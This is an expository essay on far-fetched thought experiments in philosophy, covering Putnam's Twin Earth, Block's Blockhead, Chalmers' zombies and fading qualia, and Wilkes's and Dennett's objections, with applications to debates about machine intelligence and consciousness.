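# Twin Earth and the use of far-fetched cases in arguments about AI

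## Twin Earth and what an imagined case can prove

A thought experiment is an argument that asks what would be true, or what we should say, in an imagined situation. In an ancient example, the Roman poet Lucretius argued that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge; if something stops it, that thing must lie beyond the edge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), the inference fails because a space can be finite and still have no edge, as a circle has none for someone walking round it.

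Many thought experiments use a far-fetched case, meaning a situation that nobody expects to occur or that the laws of nature may rule out. Such cases are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). To argue about what understanding is, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Others have imagined a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because somebody told it to make paperclips, usually to argue about danger. It is fair to ask whether an imagined case can support both kinds of conclusion. Twin Earth, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam invented, is closer to Searle's case. It concerns what words mean, and Putnam stated exactly which claims he wanted it to overturn.

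### Water on two planets

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, attacked two assumptions that he thought the theory of meaning had come to rest on. Both involve vocabulary that Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, explained at more length. The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. The intension of a term is the concept that goes with it. Two terms can share an extension and differ in intension. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, though the phrases differ in meaning. Philosophers took it for granted that two terms could not share an intension and differ in extension. Putnam noted that nobody had offered an argument for this.

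The two assumptions were these:

1. Knowing the meaning of a term is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, where memories and beliefs count as psychological states.
2. The meaning of a term determines its extension. Terms with the same meaning are true of the same things.

Together, they imply that what is in a speaker's head fixes what her words apply to, so if two people match in everything in their heads, each word they share must apply to the same things. "In the head" here covers only what Putnam called "narrow" states, which do not require anyone or anything else to exist. He set aside "wide" states, such as being jealous of a rival in the ordinary sense, which requires that the rival exist. The view he attacked includes even that of the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that meanings are public, abstract objects but still took grasping a meaning to be something each mind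 does by itself.

Putnam imagines a planet elsewhere in the galaxy, Twin Earth, that is very much like Earth and where people speak English. The liquid they call "water" falls as rain, fills the lakes, tastes like water and quenches thirst. But it is not H2O. It has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. (Some critics object that chemistry allows no such liquid.) A spaceship from Earth lands there, and the crew at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. When they find out what the liquid is, they send home a correction: on Twin Earth, the word "water" means XYZ. A crew from Twin Earth visiting Earth would likewise report that "water" there means H2O.

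Putnam set the case in about 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what the liquid was. Otherwise a defender of the old view could reply that people who know chemistry have different beliefs on the two planets, about H2O on one and XYZ on the other, so their psychological states differ too. The reader may suppose that Oscar1, a typical speaker on Earth, and Oscar2, his counterpart on Twin Earth, are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Whatever one believes about the liquid in his lakes, the other believes about the liquid in his own. Putnam judges that Oscar1's word "water" still applied to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and that Oscar2's applied to XYZ. Their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover that the two men understood the word differently. Two speakers in the same psychological state can therefore use a word with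 different extensions, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

Putnam bases his claim that "water" already had that extension in 1750 on how we explain such a word. When someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", she means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as most of what her community calls "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes the explanation back. It may take any amount of science to settle whether two samples are the same liquid. A speaker in 1750 who called a bucket of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake she could not detect.

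Putnam put the point more exactly by comparing two rules. Philosophers use "possible world" for a complete way that things could have been.

- On the first rule, a thing in any possible world is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff people point to in that world.
- On the second, a thing in any possible world is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff we point to in the actual world.

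Under the first rule, XYZ is water on Twin Earth, while under the second it is not water anywhere. Putnam held that the second rule gives the meaning of our word. This makes "water" a little like "here" or "I", because what it refers to depends partly on the surroundings in which people use it.

The comparison with "I" also exposes a gap in the argument. When the two Oscars each say "I", the word refers to two different men, but nobody concludes that it has two meanings. "Water" could likewise have one meaning and two extensions, which would save the first assumption and give up the second. Putnam considered this option and rejected it. He imagined that the word on Twin Earth drifts over time from "water" to "quaxel". A change of sound is not a change of meaning, so on this view "water" and "quaxel" would mean the same although they name different liquids, and he found that too odd to accept.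 *Putnam*, a set of lecture notes by deRosset (2022), separates two results. The weaker is that no psychological state fixes the extension of one's words. To reach the stronger result, that meaning itself is not in the head, Putnam has to add the premise that meaning, if there is such a thing, determines extension. The imagined case alone supports only the weaker result.

The resulting position is semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends on the speaker's surroundings and community as well as on what is in the speaker's head.

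### Pots, pans and trees

Putnam told two more stories that people tend to remember less well. In one, the pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which is as common there as aluminium is here, and the names of the two metals are swapped. Putnam supposed that only an expert could tell the pans apart. Ordinary speakers on the two planets have the same things in mind when they say "aluminium", but the word applies to different metals. The water story has the same outcome, but in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Here a metallurgist from either planet could easily distinguish the metals, so someone in the community has the knowledge that the ordinary speaker lacks.

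Putnam's other example comes from ordinary life. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he said "elm", he was referring to elms. He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold and others sell it, but only a few know how to test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers and sellers can still use the word perfectly well because they can turn to the testers when in doubt. The community as a whole has the test, so individual speakers don't need to know it. Some words, such as "chair", do not work like this, but he expected every language to have some that do. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to run, rather than a hammer, which takes one.

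In the elm and aluminium cases, what a speaker's word refers to depends on what other people know. The water case of 1750 has no experts to rely on, so the difference in reference comes from the liquid itself. The elm case also shows that this kind of dependence on the outside world is ordinary, which matters to anyone who distrusts conclusions drawn from imaginary planets.

The beech and elm example still depends partly on Twin Earth, because an opponent can insist that there is some difference in Putnam's head between the two trees. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson found one: Putnam knows that beeches are the trees which experts in his language call "beeches", and he knows no such thing about elms. deRosset replies by imagining a Twin Earth where the experts call elms "beeches". Putnam and his twin then share even the thought "the tree that our experts call a beech", but the word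 still applies to different trees. Putnam had used the same move against anyone who insisted on a hidden psychological difference. No two real speakers share every thought, so an opponent can always find a difference in a real example. The imagined case rules this out by stipulating that the twins' thoughts match.

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts. He described a man who wrongly fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, then imagined the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of that kind. Burge argued that in the second community the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all, and that what he thinks therefore depends partly on the people around him. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 6*, recounts that Putnam later came to think his own argument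 applied to thoughts too.

Externalism is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, but David Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and others still defend versions of internalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer's remark that "We're all externalists now," which Edmonds quotes, is therefore an overstatement.

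### Refuting "must" and refuting "can"

In *Thought Experiments* (1992), the philosopher Roy Sorensen sorted thought experiments into two kinds by what they refute. A necessity refuter describes a possible case in which something said to be necessary does not hold. A possibility refuter shows that something said to be possible leads to a contradiction.

Edmund Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief is the standard example of the first kind. *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments* retells it. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Jones does not get the job, but the man who does also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, and most philosophers agree that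 he did not know it. *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman* gives an example of the second kind, a refutation of polytheism. If there can be several gods, and gods are all-powerful, then two all-powerful beings can exist and have a shoving match. An irresistible force would then meet an immovable object, which is a contradiction, so there cannot be two such beings. The imagined scene in this kind of argument does not have to be possible, because the aim is to show that it is impossible.

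Twin Earth is a necessity refuter. Sorensen set out arguments of that kind as five statements which are each plausible and which, he held, cannot all be true. Putnam's argument fits the pattern:

1. Knowing a meaning is being in a psychological state, and meaning determines extension.
2. If so, then necessarily any two speakers in the same psychological state apply a word to the same things.
3. If that were so, and the two Oscars were duplicates living among different liquids, "water" would apply to the same liquid in both their mouths.
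4. But it could not apply to the same liquid, since each man's word applies to the liquid around him.
5. Two such speakers are possible.

Putnam gave up the first statement, and a critic has to give up one of the others instead. Critics who say that chemistry rules out XYZ deny the fifth, but more philosophers have attacked the fourth. Cohen (2008), in *Putnam*, considers the reply that XYZ is another kind of water, as heavy water turned out to be. He answers that heavy water was in Earth's lakes all along, at about one part in 6,500, and XYZ never was. Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that someone pointing at a lake in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam merely stipulated that they would. Bunzl, in *Bunzl on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, makes a related but less hostile point, that the argument works only if "water" kept the same reference before and after the discovery of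 its chemistry, which we assume rather than learn from the story. Bunzl seems to be right. The story depends for its force on a judgement about how words like "water" work, and it need not persuade anyone who does not share that judgement.

Bunzl and Feldman both thought Sorensen's scheme too elaborate. On their account, a good thought experiment often just shows that a general claim has an unacceptable result when applied to a particular case. Sorensen conceded that the same argument can be put in other ways, but defended his scheme as a convenient system of classification. None of the critics objects that Twin Earth probably does not exist. The choice between the two accounts hardly matters for Twin Earth, because on either one the case offers a single speaker as a counterexample to a claim about all speakers.

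### From conceivable to probable

They may still ask in what sense it could exist. "Possible" has several senses, and Putnam warned about one of them in the paper that introduced Twin Earth, writing that "conceivability is no proof of possibility". Before anyone knew the chemistry, people could coherently imagine finding out that water was not H2O. But under Putnam's second rule, nothing in any possible world counts as water unless it is the same liquid as ours, which is H2O, so what they imagined could never have been true. Cohen gives an example from arithmetic that is easier to accept. A person may find it conceivable that there is a greatest prime number, although there cannot be one. Cohen also reports that Putnam later stopped claiming that water is necessarily H2O, so Putnam's own example is in some dispute.

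Suppose someone leaves a glass of water on a kitchen table overnight. What she might find in the morning depends on the sense of "might".

It is conceivable that she would find real water with no hydrogen in the glass, meaning that one can describe this without any apparent contradiction. A person who had never heard of chemistry would see nothing wrong with the description. But if Putnam's 1973 view is correct, water without hydrogen is not possible.

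Someone might leave some water and return to find twice as much, though nobody had added any and none had come in from the air. The laws of nature forbid this, but perhaps they could have been different. If so, the event is metaphysically possible, meaning that things could have happened that way even though the actual laws rule it out.

Suppose instead that she finds a lump of ice in the glass on a warm night, because the faster molecules happened to drift to one side and the slower ones to the other. This is physically possible, meaning it is compatible with the actual laws of nature. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory of heat, the chance of heat passing from a cold body to a hot one is not zero, but it is so small that nobody has ever had reason to plan for it.

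She might also find the glass in pieces on the floor because the cat pushed it off. That is plausible because there is a cat, it can get on to the table, and cats knock things off tables. We have good reason to think every step from the way things are now to the broken glass can happen in this kitchen, though we still do not know how often it does.

She most likely finds the glass where she left it, with slightly less water in it. To call this likely, we need to know something about how nights in this kitchen usually turn out.

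Each rung of this ladder requires a different kind of evidence. Imagination is enough for the first. Metaphysical possibility requires argument, and sometimes a discovery about what a thing is. Physics settles what is physically possible. Judging plausibility requires looking at the particular kitchen, and judging probability requires counting or some substitute for it. A vivid description supports only the first rung, though it can easily seem to support the others.

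Cohen notes that Putnam meant Twin Earth to be a distant planet in our own universe, not another possible world, so Putnam took it to be physically possible. If chemistry rules out XYZ, Twin Earth is possible only in a weaker sense. The argument can still work if the claim it attacks covers every possible speaker, not just those who live under our laws of nature. A claim about what it is to know a meaning does seem to cover them all. If the old theorists had claimed only that what is in human heads usually determines what human words apply to, Twin Earth would not have counted against them.

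Finding a real Twin Earth would not help either. Feldman observes that we could stage another of Gettier's examples with real people, but that doing so would have no philosophical value, because we would know no more than before about whether it was a case of knowledge. Sorensen disagreed with the general rule that carrying out a thought experiment adds nothing. If theory tells us that a perfectly uniform hair, pulled equally at both ends, can never break, we dismiss the result as absurd, but a barber who tried it and saw the hair hold would change our minds. The barber's test bears on a judgement about what would happen, whereas Putnam's judgement is about what a word applies to once all the facts are known. On a real voyage to Twin Earth, we would only learn facts that he had already stipulated.

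The example of the glass illustrates both kinds of claim. The claim that a glass left on a table overnight cannot break is false if the cat can push it off and break it, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all possible cases, however unlikely that counterexample is. Whether to move the glass is a question about risk, which depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If the glass cost four pounds and the cat breaks one on one night in ten, leaving it out costs forty pence a night on average. If the cat breaks one on one night in ten thousand, the average cost is a twenty-fifth of a penny. The imagined case is the same in both calculations, so a claim about risk also requires observing how often the cat breaks a glass.

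## The case for far-fetched cases

People who defend far-fetched cases think the strangeness is worth accepting because an imagined case can hold everything fixed except one factor, which real life rarely allows. Putnam's two Oscars differ only in their surroundings. Two real speakers who live among different liquids also differ in upbringing, memory and brain, and if their words apply to different things, any of these might be the reason.

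### Changing one factor

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disliked such cases but explained clearly how they work, comparing them to laboratory experiments in which the researcher changes one variable and holds the others constant. Besides Twin Earth, he discussed Swampman and Blockhead. Swampman, imagined by the philosopher Donald Davidson, is an exact physical duplicate of Davidson who comes into existence when lightning strikes a swamp, and so has no past. Blockhead is a machine that converses as well as a person by looking up stored replies.

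| Case | What stays the same | What changes | What its users conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Earth | Everything inside the speaker | The surroundings | Surroundings help to fix what words apply to |
| Swampman | Inner states and future behaviour | The past, cut to nothing | A creature can have thoughts without a history |
| Blockhead | Conversation | Inner workings, cut to almost nothing | Intelligence depends on inner workings |

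Dennett's first complaint was that such an experiment yields only the reader's judgement about the case, and that nobody can control a reader's imagination as a chemist controls temperature. The disagreement over Swampman supports this complaint. Davidson thought Swampman would have no thoughts, because he held that words and thoughts get their content from a history of dealing with things in the world. Many later philosophers found it obvious from the same story that Swampman thinks, and used the case against theories on which thinking requires a history.

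Dennett also thought that such cases were too easy to invent. He asked whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom, and whether water would be ice if a demon could turn it solid at room temperature by smiling at it. He expected a biologist to take the question about the cow as a laboured joke. He made a similar point about an object that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet. Physicists who found one would have to rethink their physics and would hardly care what to call it.

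Inventing a case that points the other way is just as easy, and Dennett did so in reply to Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. In Dennett's version, somebody shows her a bright blue banana, and she says at once that it is a trick, because her complete knowledge already lets her tell blue from yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the two stories about equally persuasive, though it adds that people resist Dennett's conclusion more.

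A defender can accept the banana as fair criticism. People reinterpret real experiments too, as the encyclopedia points out, and the two versions together show that the disagreement is over whether complete physical knowledge would let Mary recognise a colour she had never seen. The cow is different because, according to *In Defense of the Twin Earth*, designing a thought experiment includes settling which thesis it tests. Someone who defines a shark by its anatomy alone has to say whether the calf is a shark, but a biologist who holds no such definition can ignore the calf. This does not weaken Twin Earth, because Putnam aimed it at two assumptions that philosophers really held.

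Richmond (2025) offers a more ambitious defence in *What really lives in the swamp?*, a reply to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Millikan held that a scientific category groups things that are alike for a reason. People share their mental capacities because they share an evolutionary past, whereas Swampman resembles us only because a philosopher described him that way. She concluded that he is not a proper example of a thinking creature, so his lack of a past shows nothing about thinking. Richmond grants all this and proposes to use Swampman as researchers use a cardboard worm. A frog will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect, and will starve among insects that keep still. By stripping away everything except size and movement, researchers find out what the frog relies on, even though cardboard is not prey. Brain injuries allow the same inference. Some patients with damage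 to one region can no longer recognise objects but can still reach for and grasp them, which suggests that reaching does not depend on that region.

Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either team which man it has. He sees no reason why the second team should be any worse at explaining how its subject remembers things or finds his way around. If it would do equally well, explanations of that kind do not depend on the subject's evolutionary past. The argument does not require anyone to decide whether Swampman "really" has thoughts, so Dennett's complaint about what to call things does not arise.

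Richmond describes a known weakness of the method, which is that removing one factor can introduce another. In one study of depth perception, the experimenters removed the cues that depend on having two eyes, and their subjects could still judge depth. The display had accidentally supplied cues that work with one eye. The experimenters could discover this by examining their equipment, but someone who imagines a case has no equipment to examine and must rule out such accidents by argument. Richmond seems right that outlandishness alone is no objection to a case, but an imagined case is harder to check than an experiment.

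### A machine with every answer stored

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The test suggests a definition of intelligence as the ability to pass it. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Ned Block set out to refute this definition in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He improved it first so that nobody could accuse him of attacking a weak version.

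One problem was that human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left the judge out and granted that someone could say what makes a reply sensible. He also defined intelligence as a capacity that its owner need not use, so that the definition would cover intelligent beings who are paralysed or who prefer to seem stupid. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks that anyone might make.

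This version survives the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can just as easily imagine someone who feels no pain but perfectly acts as if they do. But it seems that only an intelligent being could keep up a perfect act of being intelligent.

Block then described a machine that could. Its programmers consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and a typist can type only so many in an hour. The programmers pick out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. They record the chosen conversations on tape.

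When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their work, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so by the definition it is intelligent. But Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun the machine makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the tape. He compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant, because the grandmasters chose the moves.

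Block claimed only that the inner process matters, and that looking things up in a vast table is too poor a process to count as intelligence. He did not conclude that a thinking being must work as we do. If Martians talked and traded with us for years, and their psychology then turned out to be quite unlike ours, he thought it would be mere prejudice to call them unintelligent. He admitted that he could not say exactly what a richer process would have to include, but he replied that we can reject a definition without having a better one, as we could if someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive.

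Block used Putnam's own theory to answer the objection that calling the machine unintelligent just gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. XYZ passes the everyday tests for water but turns out, on inspection, not to be water. A machine may likewise pass the everyday tests for intelligence and turn out to have none, and people who then say so have not changed the meaning of the word. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows this. His argument would help the behavioural definition of intelligence only if something were wrong with the machine's conversation, but Block stipulated that every reply is sensible.

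### More replies than atoms

Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and conversations of exactly 100 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom stored one string, there would be too few for conversations of 27 words, which have 1,000^27, or 10^81, possible strings.

Most of these strings are nonsense, and the programmers can leave them out. But even if only one in 10^100 made sense, there would still be 10^200 to store. Block also described a smaller version, a branching tree that holds one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point, so only the judge's words multiply the entries. If the judge types half of the 100 words, the tree has 1,000^50, or 10^150, branches at its end. Cutting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, as he also suggested, makes very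 little difference.

Block himself raised the objection about size, estimating 10^1500 strings for an hour's test. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives 10^400 for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replied that the size doesn't matter. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so it has to hold in every possible case, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to refute it.

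An opponent might instead claim only that the definition is a law of human psychology. Block replied that physics rules out Blockhead, by limiting how much information matter can hold and how fast a signal can travel. We can imagine a universe where those limits are different but human psychology is the same. Blockhead could exist there, so the supposed law of psychology would be false even though human psychology had not changed.

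Dennett suggested requiring that the sensible replies come from a process whose demands do not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block pointed out that accepting this condition concedes his main claim, because it concerns what goes on inside the machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a definition of this kind. It scores a table of m replies, each b bits long, at log₂ m divided by mb. As entries are added, the numerator grows much more slowly than the denominator. With 10^400 entries, the numerator is only about 1,300 and the table's score is about 10^-400, however good its conversation.

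The size of Blockhead, a machine that only recites memorised answers, does matter to someone who has talked to a machine for an hour and wants to know what is probably going on inside it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Blockhead is conceivable, so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass can still be statistical proof that the machine is not merely reciting. He later used the amount of information that space can hold and transmit to calculate how long a test such a machine could pass, and he reports in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that the limit is no more than a few seconds.

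A table with one entry for every atom would cover only one in 10^220 of the 100-word strings, so a judge who typed words at random would almost immediately enter something that wasn't in it. Real judges are more predictable. They say hello and ask about the weather, and a small table could supply the replies for a while. A judge who suspects a table should therefore ask something that nobody is likely to have asked before. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recommends the same approach for language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A multiplication table that stops at 12 times 12 has no entry for 13 times 12. Similarly, questions unlike anything in the training text help to show whether a model is recalling answers or working them out. But there is so much training text that it can be hard to know what it contains.

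Both conclusions can be true. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain, but nobody would define rain as whatever wets the pavement, because a hose does that too. Blockhead refutes the definition in the same way, but since nobody could ever build it, a judge has no reason to suspect that the machine in the next room is one. Shieber adds that his argument removes only this objection to the test. A machine might combine a modest table with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and a pass is weaker evidence against that possibility than against a table alone.

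### Zombies

While Block used an imagined machine to attack a definition, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers has used an imagined creature, the zombie, to argue about what the actual world contains. A zombie, in his sense, is physically identical to a human being and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no conscious experience. It would say that coffee smells good without experiencing any smell.

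In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and later papers, Chalmers used zombies against materialism, which for this purpose is the view that the physical facts about our world fix all the other facts. Let P stand for the complete physical truth about the world, and Q for the truth that somebody is conscious. The argument then runs:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
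3. If it is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

In support of the first premise, Chalmers argued that a physical description covers how things are arranged and what they do, and that adding more physical detail never yields a statement about what anything feels like. Dennett replied that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not done so, because they leave out nearly all of what a brain does. Seifert (2015) points out in *The Impact of Underdetermination on the Philosophical Method of Cases* that every thought experiment describes its possible world only in part, which supports Dennett's suspicion. P contains far more detail than anyone could survey, and the part left out may contain a contradiction.

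The third premise follows from the definition of materialism used here, that the physical facts fix everything else. If materialism is true, a creator who had settled all the physical facts would have had nothing left to do. If a zombie world is possible, the creator would still have had to add consciousness. Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, the step from what we can conceive to what is possible.

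### From conceivable to possible

Water without hydrogen shows why that step is doubtful. We can conceive of it, but it is impossible if Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who reached a similar view independently, were right. A materialist can say the same of zombies. Perhaps consciousness is a process in the brain, just as water is H2O, and a zombie only seems possible because we have not yet understood the connection.

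Chalmers replied by restricting what counts as conceivable and by saying more exactly what conceivability is evidence for. In his strict sense, a situation is conceivable only if no amount of reasoning would uncover a contradiction. This rules out a greatest prime number, which someone might think possible, because a short proof shows that there is none. The restriction does not resolve the case of water, though, since no amount of reasoning would have told anyone in 1750 what water was made of.

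For water, Chalmers used a distinction close to Putnam's two rules. When we conceive that water is not H2O, we picture something like Twin Earth, with XYZ in the lakes. If "water" applies to whatever liquid people there point to, water is not H2O in that world. If the word applies only to our liquid, that world has no water. So the world we pictured is possible, and we went wrong only in describing it. Chalmers's general principle is that for any statement that is conceivable in the strict sense, some possible world would make the statement true if that world turned out to be the actual one.

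Kripke had already noticed why it is hard for a materialist to say that we have misdescribed the zombie world too. Another liquid could look and taste like water without being water, but anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So if there is a possible world with our physics in which nothing feels like anything, it lacks consciousness by either rule.

Chalmers allows one exception to his argument against materialism. Physics describes what particles do, but perhaps not what they are in themselves. If their hidden nature produces consciousness, then in conceiving of a zombie we may have copied only what our particles do, and a creature that copied their nature too would be conscious. Philosophers call this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and Chalmers concludes that either it is true or materialism is false. Many materialists instead reject his principle that whatever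 is conceivable in the strict sense is possible. They hold that zombies are conceivable in that sense but impossible, and that we can't explain the mismatch by saying we conceived of something else and misdescribed it. Chalmers objects that nobody has found another such case, but they can answer that consciousness may be the only one.

Peter van Inwagen raised a wider doubt in his 1998 paper "Modal Epistemology". He accepted that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood elsewhere in the room. But he compared our sense of what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works well enough across a field but is useless for the distance to the sun. One of his examples was transparent iron. We can easily picture a scientist holding up a clear sheet and announcing that it is iron, but this does not show that iron could be transparent. To show that, we would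 have to know in detail how the atoms could be arranged to let light through, which a mental picture leaves out.

On this view we should not call zombies impossible either, because we have no way of telling. This doubt applies much less to Blockhead, because we understand how to store a sentence and how to look one up, and Blockhead just needs more sentences than we could store. The zombie case depends on the connection between the physical facts and experience, which nobody understands. Van Inwagen's caution seems right about zombies, and it leaves the second premise with little support.

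### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Although Chalmers believes that zombies are possible, he holds that the right kind of machine would be conscious. He argued for this with another far-fetched case in his 1995 paper "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia".

A man is looking at something bright red. Surgeons replace one of his brain cells with a silicon chip that responds to incoming signals just as the cell did. They replace the other cells one by one until his whole brain is silicon. The pattern of causes and effects in his head stays the same throughout, so he behaves as before and keeps saying that he sees bright red.

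If the silicon man at the end has no experience, it must have disappeared somewhere along the way. If it disappeared all at once, then replacing a single cell ended all his experience, and a law of nature that allowed this would be very strange. If it faded, there was a stage at which he saw only a dim pink but sincerely said that he saw bright red. He would have been wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, even though he reasoned as well as ever. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible and concluded that the experience does not disappear.

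He used a variation to argue that the experience does not change either. The surgeons leave a man's original circuit in place beside its silicon copy and fit a switch between them. If the copy produced an experience of blue where the original produced red, flicking the switch back and forth would make his experience alternate between the two colours. Yet the man would not notice, because his brain would work the same way throughout.

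The argument depends on a judgement, as Putnam's did. The man's calm reports are no evidence in themselves, because the set-up guarantees that he would make them whether or not his experience had faded. The only reason to reject fading is that such a thorough mistake in a healthy mind seems incredible, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue may be willing to believe it. Block ended his 1981 paper with doubts about a similar case, a robot whose computer works out what your brain cells would do and acts accordingly. Shieber reports that Block later said these doubts went too far.

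Chalmers can accept both arguments because they concern different kinds of possibility. He grants that a man whose experience fades without his noticing is conceivable and therefore, by his principle, metaphysically possible. But he denies that this could happen under the laws of our world, which he thinks include basic laws connecting a system's organisation with experience. In his view, zombies are impossible only because of the actual laws, as is a glass of water that doubles overnight.

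The conceivability of a zombie version of an AI does not settle whether the AI is conscious. A zombie version of one's neighbour is just as conceivable, and nobody doubts for that reason that the neighbour is conscious. The useful questions are which laws hold in our world and how the system works inside. Chalmers's replacement argument gives reason to think a machine is conscious only if the machine copies the organisation of a conscious brain in fine detail. It gives no such reason for Blockhead, which would converse like a person but is organised completely differently, or for a language model, whose makers trained it to produce text without copying anyone's brain. Anyone who thinks that a language model is conscious, or that it is not, needs other grounds.

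## The case against far-fetched cases

Critics of far-fetched cases think van Inwagen's doubt about zombies applies much more widely. They argue that when a story departs far enough from the world we know, nobody can say what would be true in it, and a confident verdict is better evidence about the person giving it than about the subject.

### People who split like amoebas

The British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued against using far-fetched cases in her 1988 book *Real People*, mainly those about personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time. One of her targets was Derek Parfit, who imagined people dividing in two like amoebas, with each new person keeping the original's memories and character. The two new people are different from each other, so they cannot both be the original, and neither has a better claim than the other. Parfit concluded that surviving in some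 form matters more to us than remaining the same person.

Wilkes objected that the story of people splitting in two leaves out nearly everything we would need to judge it. She asked how often people split, and whether they could predict or prevent it. People who split regularly would surely have rules for deciding who owes a debt when the borrower splits, and for marriages and prison sentences. We don't know those rules, and our own developed among people who do not split, so what we would say if someone did split is a poor guide to judging the case.

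Scientists' imagined cases usually avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Simon Stevin, who asked how a chain would move if it lay over a wedge with two frictionless slopes. Suppose we add links underneath to make the chain a closed loop. If the loop began to slide, it would slide forever. A perpetual motion machine is impossible, so the chain must stay where it is. No real slope is frictionless, but we know what friction does, so we know what changes when we imagine it away.

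Wilkes added that the laws governing living things are connected, so nobody can change one and keep the rest. A full account of human perception, for example, would have to include something about language, because we usually see things as falling under some description. She concluded that a thought experiment must not break the known laws of nature, which rules out cases where people split. She also rejected cases that treat animals or computers as persons. Rejecting those would rule out much of the philosophy of artificial minds.

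The encyclopedia replies that such a ban would exclude useful science. Gravity falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. A physicist can ask what would have happened after the big bang if it had fallen to an eighth, and whether stars would still have formed. This is a good objection to the ban, but it doesn't answer Wilkes's main point. The physicist can work out the consequences from equations, and nobody has equations for a society of people who split. Adding more detail to Parfit's story might help, as the encyclopedia suggests, but Wilkes doubted that it always could. She thought that when a concept does not pick out a natural kind, there may be no fact about which details are relevant. Water is a natural kind if anything is, so this part of her criticism applies less to Putnam than to Parfit.

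### Intuitions as evidence

Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a thought experiment built to draw a particular judgement from the reader. He used plenty of them himself and didn't think they were all bad. His test was to change the details one at a time and see whether the judgement stayed the same.

Putnam's story needs this test because his wording assumes the answer. *In Defense of the Twin Earth* points out that he wrote that the seas there "contain XYZ and not water" before readers could decide whether XYZ was water. His description already rules out the view that anything that looks and tastes like water is water.

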